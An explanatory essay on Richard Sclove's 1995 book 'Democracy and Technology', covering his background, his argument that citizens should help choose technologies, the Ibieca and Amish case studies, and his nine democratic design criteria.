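# Richard Sclove's "Democracy and Technology" (1995): argument, case studies and reception

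## Where the book came from, 1970s to 1995

*Democracy and Technology* (1995) is a book by Richard Sclove, an American writer and activist who studied nuclear engineering and then political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Guilford Press published it in July 1995. Sclove argues that technologies shape social life much as laws and political institutions do. He calls all of these social structures, meaning lasting background features of a society that help shape how people act and relate to each other. He believes that people in a democracy should therefore expect a say over which technologies their society adopts and how engineers design them, just as they expect a say over their laws. Guilford wrote in its summary of the book that democratic politics "can and should supersede conventional economic reasoning" when a society decides about technology.

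In *Democratizing Technology*, an essay for *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, Sclove (1994) argued that four useful, ordinary technologies had led neighbors to gather outside less often. Cars made streets noisy and dangerous, while air conditioning, central heating and television drew people indoors. Sclove thought this a political loss as well as a social one, because people who know their neighbors are better placed to govern a town with them. The example illustrates his claim but doesn't test it, since he gave no figures for the decline or for each technology's share in it.

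### From nuclear plants to political theory

Sclove came to the subject through nuclear power. In a 1996 interview with Democracy Now!, an American news program, he called his high-school self a "techno nerd" and said that wherever he went to college, "someone tried to build a nuclear plant next door to me." Local residents were not keen on the plants. He began to ask why anyone could impose one on a community that had no say in it, a question he pursued for the next twenty years.

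Sclove did not name the plants, but he may well have had Montague, in western Massachusetts, in mind. His first degree was in environmental studies at Hampshire College, an experimental college in the same part of the state, according to *Richard Sclove*, a profile by the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes. Montague was the site of one of the best-known early fights over nuclear power. As the American Nuclear Society recounts in *The Genesis*, an activist named Sam Lovejoy toppled the meteorological tower on the proposed site, and local farmers later helped to stop the plant.

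He then talked his way into MIT's nuclear engineering department to get what he described to Democracy Now! as, in effect, a master's degree in "anti-nuclear engineering." He worked on energy policy in Washington, then returned to MIT for a doctorate in political science on how to democratize decisions about science and technology. MIT's doctoral program in the history and social study of science and technology (HASTS) lists his dissertation, "Technology and Freedom: A Prescriptive Theory of Technological Design and Practice in Democratic ..." under the year 1986, with the political philosopher Joshua Cohen as adviser.

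The word "prescriptive" distinguishes Sclove from the many scholars who were describing how technology and society affect one another. He wanted to work out what a democratic society ought to build. He went on to a postdoctoral fellowship in economics at Berkeley, which helps explain why he spends so much of the book arguing with economists. Westhues (1996), in *Review of Richard E. Sclove, Democracy and Technology*, singled out the detail of that critique as one reason the book was original.

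Sclove seems to have kept the old title for most of the nine years between the dissertation and the book. The author's note to his *Chronicle* essay of January 1994 announced a forthcoming Guilford book called *Technology and Freedom*. Guilford published it eighteen months later as *Democracy and Technology*. Freedom remained part of the argument. Doughty (1998), reviewing the book for *The Innovation Journal*, took its simple message to be that societies can evolve in which "people live in greater freedom" and have more influence over their circumstances.

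By then Sclove was running the Loka Institute, a small nonprofit he had founded in Amherst, Massachusetts, to press for more public say in science and technology policy. He was an organizer as much as a scholar. When the *Chronicle* essay circulated by e-mail in August 1994, it ended with a request for sympathetic readers to print it and mail copies to their senators and the White House science office.

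### Neutral tools and runaway machines

Sclove had to rebut two common beliefs before he could make his own argument. One is that technology is neutral. On this view, a hammer can build a house or break a skull, and the moral question concerns the person holding it. If that is right, citizens have no reason to take a political interest in design, because they can wait until a machine exists and then argue about its use.

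The other belief is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. Chandler (1995) described it as still the most popular and influential theory of how technology and society are related, though scholars were increasingly critical of it. It has optimistic and pessimistic versions. The pessimistic ones include the theories of Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, which the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Subversive Rationalization*, summed up as the belief that people have become little more than objects of technique, parts of a mechanism they made themselves. Feenberg rejected that conclusion, as Sclove did. The political scientist Langdon Winner had already devoted a book, *Autonomous Technology* (1977), to the fear of runaway technology, which he treated as a recurring theme of political thought.

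Sclove liked to point out how much technology's optimists and pessimists agree on. In 1996 he told Democracy Now! that Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House and a self-described futurist, had something in common with the Unabomber, who had waged a mail-bomb campaign against industrial society. Both treated technology as a "seamless juggernaut." Gingrich wanted people to love all of it and adapt, while the extreme Luddite wanted to blow all of it up. Both overlooked the fact that particular people in particular institutions make the decisions about technology and could make different ones. Sclove himself leaned toward the pessimists by temperament. When *The Boston Herald* asked him about technophobia in 1994, he said that society "could benefit from a little more of it," a passage preserved in Elon University's collection of predictions.

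In a passage from the book that Doughty quotes, Sclove argued that these two misperceptions "actually enhance" the structural importance of technologies, because people who hold them hardly notice the influence that technologies have. Someone who thinks a new road is only a way of getting to work will not ask what it does to the town, and someone who thinks the road is inevitable will see little use in asking. The road is then built, with social effects that nobody chose.

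The argument works better against neutrality than against determinism. Heidegger and Ellul recognized what technology does to people and wrote about it at length. Determinists don't believe there are alternatives, and the best answer to them is evidence that different communities, faced with the same device, have made different choices and kept to them. Sclove put one such case, the Old Order Amish, near the front of his book.

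### Winner's artifacts and Barber's citizens

Sclove's alternative to seeing technology as neutral or unstoppable owes a good deal to Winner, who edited a 1992 collection to which Sclove contributed a chapter on democratic theory and technological design. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) argued that machines and structures can embody forms of power and authority. By "politics" he meant arrangements of power and authority among people, and the activities within them. The critic Lewis Mumford had already divided technologies into authoritarian and democratic kinds in the 1960s, and opponents of nuclear power took up similar language. Winner quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought that wider use of nuclear power must push society toward authoritarianism. Sclove's student politics and his later theory therefore drew on some of the same material.

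Winner distinguished two ways an artifact can be political. Its design or arrangement can settle a dispute within a community. It can also seem to require a certain kind of political order, or at least to fit that order best, as Hayes believed of nuclear power. Winner thought claims of this second, stronger kind were much harder to establish.

Winner's most famous example of a design that settles a dispute is shaky. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and parks for half a century, Winner wrote that Moses had some two hundred overpasses on Long Island built too low for buses. Poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, would have trouble reaching Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later argued that the story is factually wrong, and he continued the dispute with the scholars Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper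 in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999). Campanella (2017), in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, returned to whether Moses ordered the low bridges to keep buses out and concluded that "the truth is complex."

Winner's thesis holds without the bridge example. The mechanical tomato harvester supports it better, because the argument doesn't depend on anyone having intended harm. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine from the late 1940s onward. It cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and picks a row in a single pass, and it saved growers roughly five to seven dollars a ton over hand picking. It also cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, though total production rose. Winner cites an estimate that mechanization had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the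 late 1970s. Plant breeders also developed hardier, less tasty tomatoes that could withstand the machine's rough handling.

Other pressures may also have helped drive out small growers, and Winner does not try to separate their effects from the harvester's. Still, the case has the features that came to matter most to Sclove. A public university did the research. The machine did what its designers intended, and it also reorganized rural life. The people it harmed had no part in the decision, and when Winner wrote, lawyers for a group of farmworkers were suing the university for spending tax money to benefit a handful of private interests. The university replied that to accept the charge "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application." This objection is serious, because nearly every useful invention hurts somebody, and a rule that let any injured party stop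 research would stop most of it. Answering it requires an account of who should weigh the gains against the losses, and how.

Winner said that he wanted to indicate the dimensions of the problem, not to settle it. For what Winner left out, Sclove turned to democratic theory, and especially to the political theorist Benjamin Barber, who distinguished "thin" from "strong" democracy. Thin democracy is little more than competitive elections. Strong democracy, as Westhues explains it, means that citizens take an active part in political debate and continually define and redefine the options they choose from.

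The part about options is the one that bears on technology. Voters in a thin democracy can throw out a government, but they seldom get to vote on the layout of the telephone network or the design of a tomato harvester. Engineers and investors have fixed most of what matters by the time such things reach the public, and citizens can then choose only whether to buy. Sclove made the same complaint about the internet in his Democracy Now! interview. Other people worried about who would get access to it, but he thought it was more urgent to ask what they would be getting access to, since the public had no voice in designing the system and profit was driving it. Sclove called it "a covert politics" when companies and government agencies settle such matters out of sight, according to Scott London's review of the book, which Elon University excerpts.

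### Washington after the Cold War

Sclove finished the book while the US government was rethinking the purpose of its research. The collapse of the Soviet Union had removed the main reason for decades of military research, and the Clinton administration and Congress wanted new technology to help American companies compete in world markets. In his 1994 essay, Sclove listed plans that included robotics, high-speed trains, the "information superhighway" and industrial partnerships for the national weapons laboratories. He called this a beguiling vision that left out democracy. Few of the citizens, workers or communities whose taxes would help pay for the plans had been asked about them.

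Citing unnamed government officials, Sclove wrote that three groups dominated technology policy: the Pentagon with the weapons laboratories, elite academic scientists, and business. He added a joke by the political scientist Philip Frankenfeld, who had likened so narrow a debate to "the sound of one wagon circling." Sclove thought ordinary citizens and public interest groups had hardly any influence.

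His most concrete evidence was the budget of the Technology Reinvestment Project, a Pentagon-directed program to develop commercial technologies. It was due to receive $474 million that fiscal year, by his account more than twice the appropriation for the comparable civilian program, the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program. Sclove worried less about the money than about the military's habits of secrecy and central command. If the armed forces steered more of the civilian economy, he thought, the public might have fewer chances to influence it.

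The figure shows where money was going, but not that citizens had no influence. Sclove himself noted that lobbying by people with disabilities had proved that public transit could accommodate wheelchairs, despite claims to the contrary. He could fairly say that such victories came from outside pressure, often late, and that no regular procedure involved the public from the start. He thought the delay was expensive for industry too. By his account, Monsanto spent $300 million developing a synthetic hormone to raise cows' milk production, then faced years of opposition from consumers and family farmers that citizens could have warned it about. He wanted procedures that would involve people early, such as the panels of lay citizens that Denmark was already using, and he thought the end of the Cold War offered an opportunity that might not recur in his lifetime.

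In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small public body whose job was to think ahead about technology. The idea of technology assessment grew out of concern about environmental damage, but according to Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, Congress set up the office mainly because it wanted technical advice independent of the executive branch. OTA therefore worked for legislators. Only its governing board and the senior members of congressional committees could request a study, and the office had to set out policy options without recommending one (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, *The New York Times*).

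That is a long way from strong democracy, though OTA was more open to the public than this suggests. Representative Amo Houghton, the New York Republican who chaired its board, recalled in a tribute reprinted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) that nearly 15,000 people had been involved in a major offshore energy study that the office began as early as 1975. Sclove reported in his essay that, at an OTA briefing, the political scientist Norman Vig recommended the Danish citizen panels as a model for the United States.

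After Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget. OTA employed some 190 people and cost about $22 million a year, roughly a tenth of the planned cut. One year of funding for the Technology Reinvestment Project would have covered OTA's costs for more than twenty years. Critics told Leary that OTA's reports often arrived after Congress had written the relevant legislation, and that other agencies could do the work. The director conceded that reports sometimes lagged, but said his staff gave interim findings when members asked for them. Supporters also blamed the office's careful neutrality. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," said John Gibbons, who had run OTA for fourteen years before he became President Clinton's science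 adviser. The office dealt mainly with senior members, and the newcomers who now held power barely knew it.

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its own source of expert advice on technology, at the end of September 1995. Houghton gave the closing date as Friday, September 29, while Leary's article gives September 30, the last day of the fiscal year. Sclove's book, which he wrote to argue that expert advice to legislators was not enough, had come out about two months earlier.

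## Ibieca and the Amish: the two cases and the evidence behind them

Sclove opened the book with two rural examples. In Ibieca, a small village in Aragon, in northeastern Spain, a welcome improvement changed village life in ways nobody had planned. The Old Order Amish, Christian communities in North America, decide together which machines their members may use. Sclove used Ibieca to argue against the belief that technology is neutral, and the Amish to argue against the belief that nobody can stop it.

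### Running water in Ibieca

The houses of Ibieca got running water in the early 1970s. Until then, people had fetched water from the village fountain, and women had scrubbed laundry by hand at a public washbasin. According to Sclove, the pipes made trips to the fountain unnecessary. Families then gradually bought washing machines, and fewer women went to the washbasin. The fountain and washbasin, which had been among the liveliest places in the village, were soon almost deserted.

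Women gained the most from this but, in Sclove's account, also lost a good deal. They no longer had to scrub at the washbasin, but they lost the hours they had spent there talking about the men and village affairs, gossip that Sclove thought gave them some political power. Men had hauled water with the help of children and donkeys, and they began to grow less familiar with both. The children lost a daily job they had done alongside adults. Donkeys had less work, and villagers came to rely more on tractors.

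Sclove concluded that running water had helped weaken the villagers' bonds with one another, with their animals and with the land. He calls such results nonfocal effects, meaning what a technology does to social life beyond the purpose for which people adopt it. He claimed only that the water contributed, but it is hard to tell from his short account how much it did, or what else was happening in the village.

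### What else was happening in the village

Much else was changing in Ibieca. Sclove took the case from *Remaking Ibieca* (1984), an ethnography by the anthropologist Susan Harding that covers far more than the water supply. Lem (1986) writes in *Susan Friend Harding, Remaking Ibieca*, a review for the journal *Culture*, that Harding followed individuals and families between 1950 and 1975 to explain how the village moved from labor-intensive farming to mechanized farming for the market. Lem's summary of the argument doesn't mention water pipes.

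Harding's explanation centers on the household, or *casa*, a word that covers both the people of a house and their property. Each casa adjusted as best it could to the Franco government's agricultural reforms and to changing markets. Farms mechanized rapidly, which left families with more workers than they needed, and people began to move away. The stem family, in which an heir stays on in the parents' house, declined. Social ties between casas broke down, and landowners and laborers, who had once owed each other favors and duties, now only exchanged work for wages.

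Ibieca had already been changing for about twenty years when the pipes arrived. The village was losing people, so fewer of them would have gathered at the fountain even without indoor plumbing. Sclove's argument is also weak where it links the pipes to the tractors. Farmers were already mechanizing in response to government programs and market conditions, so they had reason to give up their donkeys without piped water.

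The narrower part of Sclove's story, about why the washbasin emptied, holds up better. Migration can reduce the number of women at a washbasin, but it doesn't explain why those who stayed in the village stopped going. Piped water and washing machines explain that quite well. Sclove infers from the empty washbasin that the community weakened, but the women may have kept meeting somewhere else. To test his inference, one would want to compare Ibieca with a similar village that got piped water ten years earlier or later, and he doesn't offer one.

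Lem had a related complaint about Harding, who treated social change as the death of a way of life and then wavered in her last chapters over which parts had died. Lem would have preferred to ask how old forms turned into new ones. She also thought Harding relied too much on the motives of individual households, when Harding's own evidence pointed to the state and the market. Both criticisms apply more strongly to Sclove, who reduced 25 years of upheaval to a story about water.

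The women met at the washbasin because they had laundry to scrub, so anyone who regrets the end of their conversations also has to consider that drudgery. Sclove acknowledged that the work was arduous, and he didn't argue that the village should have refused the pipes.

### Whether the villagers chose badly

By Lem's account, Harding found that the villagers took part willingly in the transformation, and that it began before consumer culture reached them. She didn't think they were foolish or had been seduced by consumer goods. They wanted to preserve their casas, as their ancestors had done under one regime after another. According to the publisher's summary on AbeBooks, they decided to buy, sell, rent and borrow in new ways, which changed the way of life they were trying to keep.

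Laundry has the same structure. A family considering a washing machine compares it with scrubbing by hand and easily prefers the machine. But the companionship at the washbasin depends on what other families do, and one woman can't preserve it by continuing to scrub. Every household can therefore choose sensibly while the village loses something most of its people would have liked to keep. Economists call this a collective action problem.

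So the villagers probably didn't choose badly, given the options each of them had. Nothing in Sclove's account suggests that anyone offered the village as a whole a wider choice, such as piping water to the houses and also setting up a laundry with shared washing machines. The women might have preferred their privacy. But Spain was a dictatorship until Franco died in 1975, and Ibieca had no freely elected council that could have asked them. This limits what we can learn from the case about democracies, although Sclove complained that democracies seldom ask such questions either.

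### How an Amish district judges a technology

The Amish do ask how a technology will affect their community before they adopt it. They descend from a Swiss and Alsatian religious movement of the 1690s, and in 2015 more than 300,000 of them lived in thirty-one American states and eastern Canada, as the historian Steven Nolt reported in *You hold the whole world in your hand*. They have no national headquarters. Each church district makes its own rules, so one district may forbid what its neighbor permits.

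Amish people rarely object to a machine as evil in itself. They want to know how it will "affect us as a people, as a community, as a church," in the words of a minister quoted by Peaceful Societies, a University of North Carolina at Greensboro website, in its summary of work by Jameson Wetmore, an engineer who became a social researcher. In *Amish Technology*, Wetmore (2007) argued that the Amish choose technologies that reinforce values such as humility, equality and simplicity. They also use technology to keep themselves distinct from outsiders. The horse-drawn buggy serves both purposes. A car lets its owner outdo the neighbors and leave them behind, but buggies look much alike and all travel at about 10 or 12 miles an hour, so nobody can show off in one.

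This way of thinking produces rules that can seem absurd. Some Amish farmers may use a tractor at the barn but not in the field. Others may use one in the field if it has steel wheels, which stop anyone from driving it on the road like a car. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013), a guide that refers readers to the sociologist Donald Kraybill's books, defends such distinctions as cultural adaptations that have slowed social change. The rules have little to do with a love of nature. Many Amish farmers eagerly use pesticides and genetically modified seed, and Kraybill estimated that only 10 to 15 percent of the Amish are allied with the Green movement, according to MIT Technology Review.

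A district usually has sixteen to twenty households and is led by a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. Its rules of conduct are the Ordnung, which members almost always pass on by word of mouth. Nolt explained that they review it twice a year, before communion, and that every baptized man and woman has an equal vote. Anyone who wants a change bears the burden of proof. A bishop can't decide for the church, but he manages the agenda. He can delay a vote on something new, or overlook it while people start using it.

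Amish people often start using a technology before their district has discussed it. In an interview that UnHerd quotes, Wetmore gave the example of a man who gets fed up with his axe and buys a chainsaw. The neighbors may give him stern looks, but he has broken no rule. At the next six-monthly discussion, the district asks whether it wants chainsaws.

Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, described a more deliberate kind of trial in The Technium's *Amish Hackers* (2009), an essay based on several visits. An enthusiast asks the bishop for permission to try a new device. The bishop agrees, provided the man gives it up if the church decides it is hurting him or others. Everyone watches what happens, and the bishops can still say no years later. Some Amish got credit cards under such trials, presumably for their businesses. Some of them overspent, their families had to help them out of debt,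 and the elders ruled against the cards.

Kelly writes that bishops and elders decide, while Nolt writes that the members vote. Practice varies, so both may be right, and a vote can also ratify what the leaders have already settled in conversation. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Lindsay Ems, a media scholar who spent three years studying Amish communities, found that church leaders often have more influence over change through informal talks with members than through the formal process. Asked how his church reached its decisions, an Amish man named Harvey answered, "I am not involved; that's above me," according to *Distraction* (2019). Harvey knew the reasons for the decisions, so his leaders had evidently explained them, but this still falls some way short of the strong democracy that Sclove wanted.

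### The telephone at the end of the lane

The telephone is the best example of the procedure, because the Amish have been arguing about it for more than a century. In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones like everyone else. Gossip over the lines caused a series of quarrels, and in 1910, as Nolt recounts, the households disconnected their phones together. The church had decided that a telephone removes the dress, gestures and silences that give a conversation its meaning. The Lancaster Amish objected to gossip over the telephone, unlike the face-to-face gossip among women that Sclove valued in Ibieca.

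The Amish still needed to make some calls, so families put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes, close enough for necessary calls but far enough away to discourage chatting. Business owners later moved their phones closer to their shops. Some still advertise a "best time to call," such as 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner stands beside an outdoor phone. The churches allowed some uses of the telephone and discouraged others by controlling where it stood and who shared it.

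The Amish have taken a similar approach to power. Many Amish workshops run saws and sanders on compressed air from a diesel engine, without a connection to the public grid. Kelly found that air power had spread to the house, where it could drive blenders, sewing machines and washing machines. The Amish who use these washing machines have given up scrubbing by hand, as the women of Ibieca did.

Cell phones have been harder to restrict. Building contractors began using them in the early 1990s because the new houses they worked on had no phone lines yet. In one account Kelly heard, the first people to ask permission were two ministers who were also contractors, and the bishops suggested leaving the phones in their hired drivers' vans. Opposition grew once the phones could send texts and take pictures, and again after 2007, when they gained internet access. In parts of Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania,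 Nolt found districts whose members had given up their cell phones for a wireless box attached to an ordinary handset, which could make calls but couldn't send texts or go online.

Ems described a similar device, the black-box phone, in a settlement from which about a hundred construction crews left for work each day. The phone runs off a car's cigarette lighter and is deliberately too bulky to carry around. The crew shares it and can overhear every call. Ministers hoped it would make private cell phones unnecessary.

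It doesn't seem to have done so. Ems often met people who owned cell phones despite their church's rule against them, including a minister who also had a Facebook account. She took this as evidence that members are free to adapt the rules to their work and values. A less generous reading is that the rules were failing. Peaceful Societies (2007) noted that bishops who disapproved of cell phones did not know who had one, and that a spokesman for some of them worried that members no longer respected church authority enough. Amish trials depend on neighbors seeing how a device affects its owner, and they can't watch a phone in a pocket the way they can watch a booth at the end of a lane.

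Computers have set off the same argument. In 2005 Allen Hoover, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite, began selling Amish and Mennonite businesses a word processor with no modem, sound, photographs or games. "It has not made me a popular person," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*, 2026).

Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, published in *New York Magazine* in May 2026, reported that some Amish in Holmes County, Ohio, had begun to use ChatGPT. German visited Daniel Wengerd, a minister who had used it to help write his wife a Valentine. Wengerd had taken part in his congregation's decisions to bar smartphones and social media but allow flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and a filtered internet connection. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells how his relative Lewis Wengerd, who needed to research an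 excavating machine and had no computer at hand, dialed 1-800-CHATGPT from his flip phone. The smartphone ban didn't stop him because he could reach the chatbot through an ordinary phone call.

Few Amish people have done anything like this. Marcus Yoder, a historian who works at a local heritage center, estimated that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and that under 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of around 40,000, that makes 2,000 people at most. The users German described came largely from one extended family and used the chatbot mainly for business emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Most of them seem to have kept it at work. Harrison Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that John Wengerd, who is 19, said he couldn't lie in bed asking the chatbot questions because it wasn't within reach when he got home. It is still early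 by Amish standards, and a church that tolerates the chatbot now may later rule against it, as other churches did with credit cards.

### Bishops, women and outsiders

The Amish are an awkward model for a book about democracy because all their leaders are men. Women have an equal vote, and Nolt had heard of cases in which their opinions were decisive, but a woman can never manage the agenda as a bishop does. The rules are also stricter in the home than in the shop or on a building site, and Ems points out that the Amish strictly enforce gender roles, so women probably bear more of the inconvenience. Kelly found that women had welcomed cell phones for keeping in touch with distant relatives, while the bishops worried that people could hide the phones.

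Members consent in a sense, because the Amish baptize adults and young people decide whether to join. Kelly met an 18-year-old who, in thinking about that decision, could not imagine raising his future children without restrictions. But he had grown up with little formal schooling and few ties outside the community, and members who break with the church after baptism may face shunning, which Ems says can be devastating. People who vote under such pressure are not free in the way Sclove wanted citizens to be.

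Religion raises a separate difficulty. Kelly thought that Amish practice ultimately rests on belief and that the Amish often have no logical reasons for their policies. That seems too strong, given how clearly many of them explain their rules about the car and the telephone. But they find one another's reasons persuasive because they already agree on what a good life is, and the citizens of a large modern country do not. A district of twenty households that share a faith can settle on a rule about telephones, but it doesn't follow that a city like Chicago could.

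The Amish also rely on people who make other choices. They refuse to own cars but hire drivers who do. Wetmore remarked that they "use us as an experiment," watching how a new device affects their neighbors before deciding whether to accept it, which would be impossible if everyone waited.

The Amish are still evidence against technological determinism. They had access to the same machines as everyone else, and for more than a century they have chosen differently. They numbered several thousand in 1910 and about a quarter of a million in 2010, according to *Q&A*, an interview with the Penn State demographer Cory Anderson (Yu, 2026). Large families account for much of that growth, so it doesn't show much about whether the rules are wise. But a group can evidently give up the car without dying out, whether bishops or voters make the decision.

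Sclove can also separate some of the Amish methods from the faith. A secular town could try something for a year before committing to it, or share a machine that every household would otherwise buy. Risse (2023) drew a broad lesson of this kind in *Learning from the Amish*, arguing that technology should be about as central to mainstream politics as it is to Amish life. Kelly was less sure that other people could adopt the method. He wrote that they are good at trying new things but bad at giving them up together, and he had seen no sign of that changing. The Amish case can't show whether citizens who share no religion would do any better, so Sclove had to turn to secular experiments such as Denmark's citizen panels for evidence.

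## The 1995 argument: from social structure to democratic choice

Before Sclove could recommend Danish citizen panels to Americans, he had to explain why the public should choose its technologies at all. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Citizens of a democracy should be able to help shape the basic circumstances of their lives.
2. Technologies make up part of those circumstances, as laws and institutions do.
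3. Citizens should therefore be able to help decide which technologies their society adopts and how engineers design them.

The first premise is close to a definition. In an interview with NETFUTURE (1996), an online newsletter about technology and responsibility, Sclove described democracy as people's ability to influence the basic circumstances of their lives. The word "basic" matters because someone can accept both premises and still think that voters don't need a say in minor technologies, such as a new kind of stapler. Sclove seems to have agreed, since in his 1994 essay he wanted formal reviews only for significant innovations and major installations, such as large power plants.

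The argument fails without its first premise. Andrew Feenberg, who rejected determinism as Sclove did, also argued that the public should have a say in technology because it embodies social values. *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?* objects that Feenberg lacked the ethical resources to justify that step. Experts may build their own values into a machine, but novelists also build values into novels, and nobody proposes that the public should vote on those. Sclove avoids this problem by starting from what a democracy owes its citizens. His argument is weaker against people who reject that starting point because they believe owners may do as they like with their property.

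### What a technology does besides its job

The second premise depends on effects that people seldom think about. Brey (2005) repeats a modest example from the book, the modern sofa with two or three separate seat cushions. The cushions mark out a space for each sitter, whereas a Japanese futon sofa-bed has no such divisions. The sofa therefore fits and perpetuates the Western emphasis on privacy and individuality.

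People buy a sofa to sit on, and the boundaries it sets between sitters are what Sclove calls a nonfocal effect. His broader term, polypotency, means that a technology has many functions, effects and meanings at once. A sofa also teaches people a little about manners, for example. Asking only what a sofa is for gives a correct answer but leaves out these other effects.

Sclove thought that such effects are stronger because they go unnoticed. People argue about a bill before it becomes law and can campaign to repeal it afterward, but they don't do this with a sofa. That is a good reason to expect less resistance to a technology than to a law, but it doesn't show that the technology's effect is large. People also overlook effects because they are tiny, and the sofa's influence on Western privacy may be one of those.

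The cars, air conditioners and televisions that Sclove blamed for emptying American streets are a better example. He told Democracy Now! to "put them all together," and their combined effect is what matters. An official who reviewed each machine separately would probably have approved all three, having no reason to mention television in a report on air conditioning. These changes also affected people who owned none of the machines. A family without a car still lived on a noisy street, and a family that kept sitting on its porch had fewer neighbors to talk to.

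Sclove made a similar point about highways. He asked NETFUTURE readers to imagine people in 1957 discussing the social consequences of the new interstate system. If they talked only about life on the road, they would miss nearly everything important, including the bulldozed city neighborhoods and the jobs that moved to suburbs poor people couldn't reach. He thought most writing about the internet in 1996 made this mistake.

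### Democracy before costs and benefits

Sclove complained to Democracy Now! that economic considerations dominate most decisions about technology, and he wanted democracy to be a "first-order consideration." He reasoned that people need democracy to decide what else matters to them. Every cost-benefit analysis starts from somebody's judgment about which costs to count, and he thought citizens should make that judgment.

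This reasoning supports guaranteeing a minimum of democracy better than it supports always putting democracy first. People also need food and health before they can decide anything, but that doesn't make every small gain in health more important than every other good. Air conditioning keeps old people alive in heat waves, so it makes sense for a town to keep it even if neighbors talk less as a result. Nothing in Sclove's example suggests that he would have disagreed. He can fairly claim that a society shouldn't give up its ability to govern itself, and that analysts should count the smaller losses too.

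Sclove illustrated a more specific complaint about markets with online shopping. Each online purchase takes a little revenue from the shops downtown. One person who refuses to shop online can't stop this, Sclove told NETFUTURE, because most other people won't foresee the collective result. The women of Ibieca had the same problem with their laundry. Once enough shops have closed, people who preferred them have to buy online too, and the sales figures then make it seem that everyone likes shopping online. Sclove called this a "cybernetic Wal-Mart effect."

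According to Parsons's *Review of “Making Technology Democratic”*, a blog post on the essay in which Sclove condensed his argument, Sclove expected productivity to rise if nobody attended to technology's social effects. He also expected weaker community bonds, less political engagement and wider gaps in wealth.

Economists already have remedies for most of these side effects. They have studied such effects at least since 1920, when Arthur Pigou recommended that governments tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to other people. Drivers taxed for the noise and danger they cause would drive only when the trip was worth it. Where a tax is impractical, a regulator can set a limit, and neither remedy requires consulting citizens about the design of a car.

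Dale Lehman, a reader, applied this reasoning to the early web in a letter to the same issue of NETFUTURE. He blamed the lack of a price for the clutter of useless sites that made useful ones harder to find. Minitel, the French forerunner of the web, had begun charging services a monthly registration fee as their number reached 10,000. Lehman conceded that prices could only reduce the problem, because solving it also required a stronger sense of responsibility and community.

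In a 1994 *Washington Post* passage preserved by Elon University, Sclove and the writer Jeffrey Scheuer proposed a modest tax on online shopping, with the revenue going to local community projects. So Sclove had no objection to using a tax, as an economist might, but they would disagree about how to set it. An economist would estimate the damage in money, while Sclove wanted society to decide on a balance between electronic commerce and face-to-face life.

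The economist's method is better for exhaust fumes, because doctors can measure the illness they cause. It works much less well for street life. An analyst could ask residents what they would pay for a livelier street, but rich people can offer more, and people who have never lived on such a street may not know what they are missing. Voters would also have to guess at its value, but in a public decision citizens can argue about the guess and revise it.

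In *For Architects of the Info-Highway, Some Lessons From the Concrete Interstate*, Sclove and Scheuer argued that consumers had not demanded the interstates. They wrote that car sales were slack when Congress passed the highway act of 1956, and that carmakers, road builders and real estate interests had pushed for it. The act reserved gasoline taxes for highways, public transit declined, and more people had to buy a car to reach a shop or a job. Sclove and Scheuer also wrote that only about half of families owned a car in 1956. That looks low, since the 1960 census found that nearly four in five households had one.

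An economist could reply that an elected legislature did all this, and that a free market with proper prices might have built fewer roads. That is a fair objection to anyone who thinks political control is enough by itself. Sclove and Scheuer argued that Congress had heard from the wrong people. They thought the country would probably have smaller highways and better transit if people without cars had taken part. They could point to the many communities, rich and poor, that fought new freeways in the 1960s and early 1970s. But plenty of families wanted a house in the suburbs, so a fuller public debate in 1956 might have produced similar roads.

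### Nine tests for a democratic technology

Participation does not guarantee a democratic result. A town could hold an exemplary debate and then approve a factory that poisons the next town downstream. Sclove therefore proposed democratic design criteria, provisional tests for whether a technology is compatible with democracy. The book lists nine, which run in paraphrase as follows:

| Aim | Criteria |
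|---|---|
| Community | A. Balance technologies that people use together, technologies they use individually and technologies that connect communities. Avoid any that create authoritarian relationships. |
| Work | B. Seek varied, flexible and fulfilling work. Avoid work that is meaningless or damages people's autonomy. |
| Politics | C. Avoid technologies that promote distorted or impoverished beliefs. |
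| | D. Help disadvantaged people take a full part in social, economic and political life. Avoid technologies that support illegitimate hierarchies. |
| Self-government | E. Keep harmful effects within the boundaries of the local political jurisdiction. |
| | F. Seek local economic self-reliance. |
| | G. Seek technologies and public spaces that suit a decentralized, egalitarian and globally aware politics. |
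| Durability | H. Seek ecological sustainability. |
| | I. Seek technologies that are flexible locally and varied globally. |

Sclove hoped that both designers and voters would use the list. *Economic and Political Contexts for Participatory Design* (Greenbaum, 1996) announced a conference talk in which Sclove would present the criteria as a way to broaden participatory design, the practice of involving future users in designing a system. Users alone would be too small a group for his purposes, since a shopkeeper with no computer could still lose her business to the internet.

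Sclove applied these tests to computer networks in a passage that Elon University quotes from the book. He wrote that networks fail the test of "egalitarian empowerment", which is essentially criterion D, if well-connected people can lobby senators electronically while their poorer neighbors can't get online. They fail the test of local self-government, the concern of criterion G, if time spent in distant networks leaves people less able to govern the places where they live.

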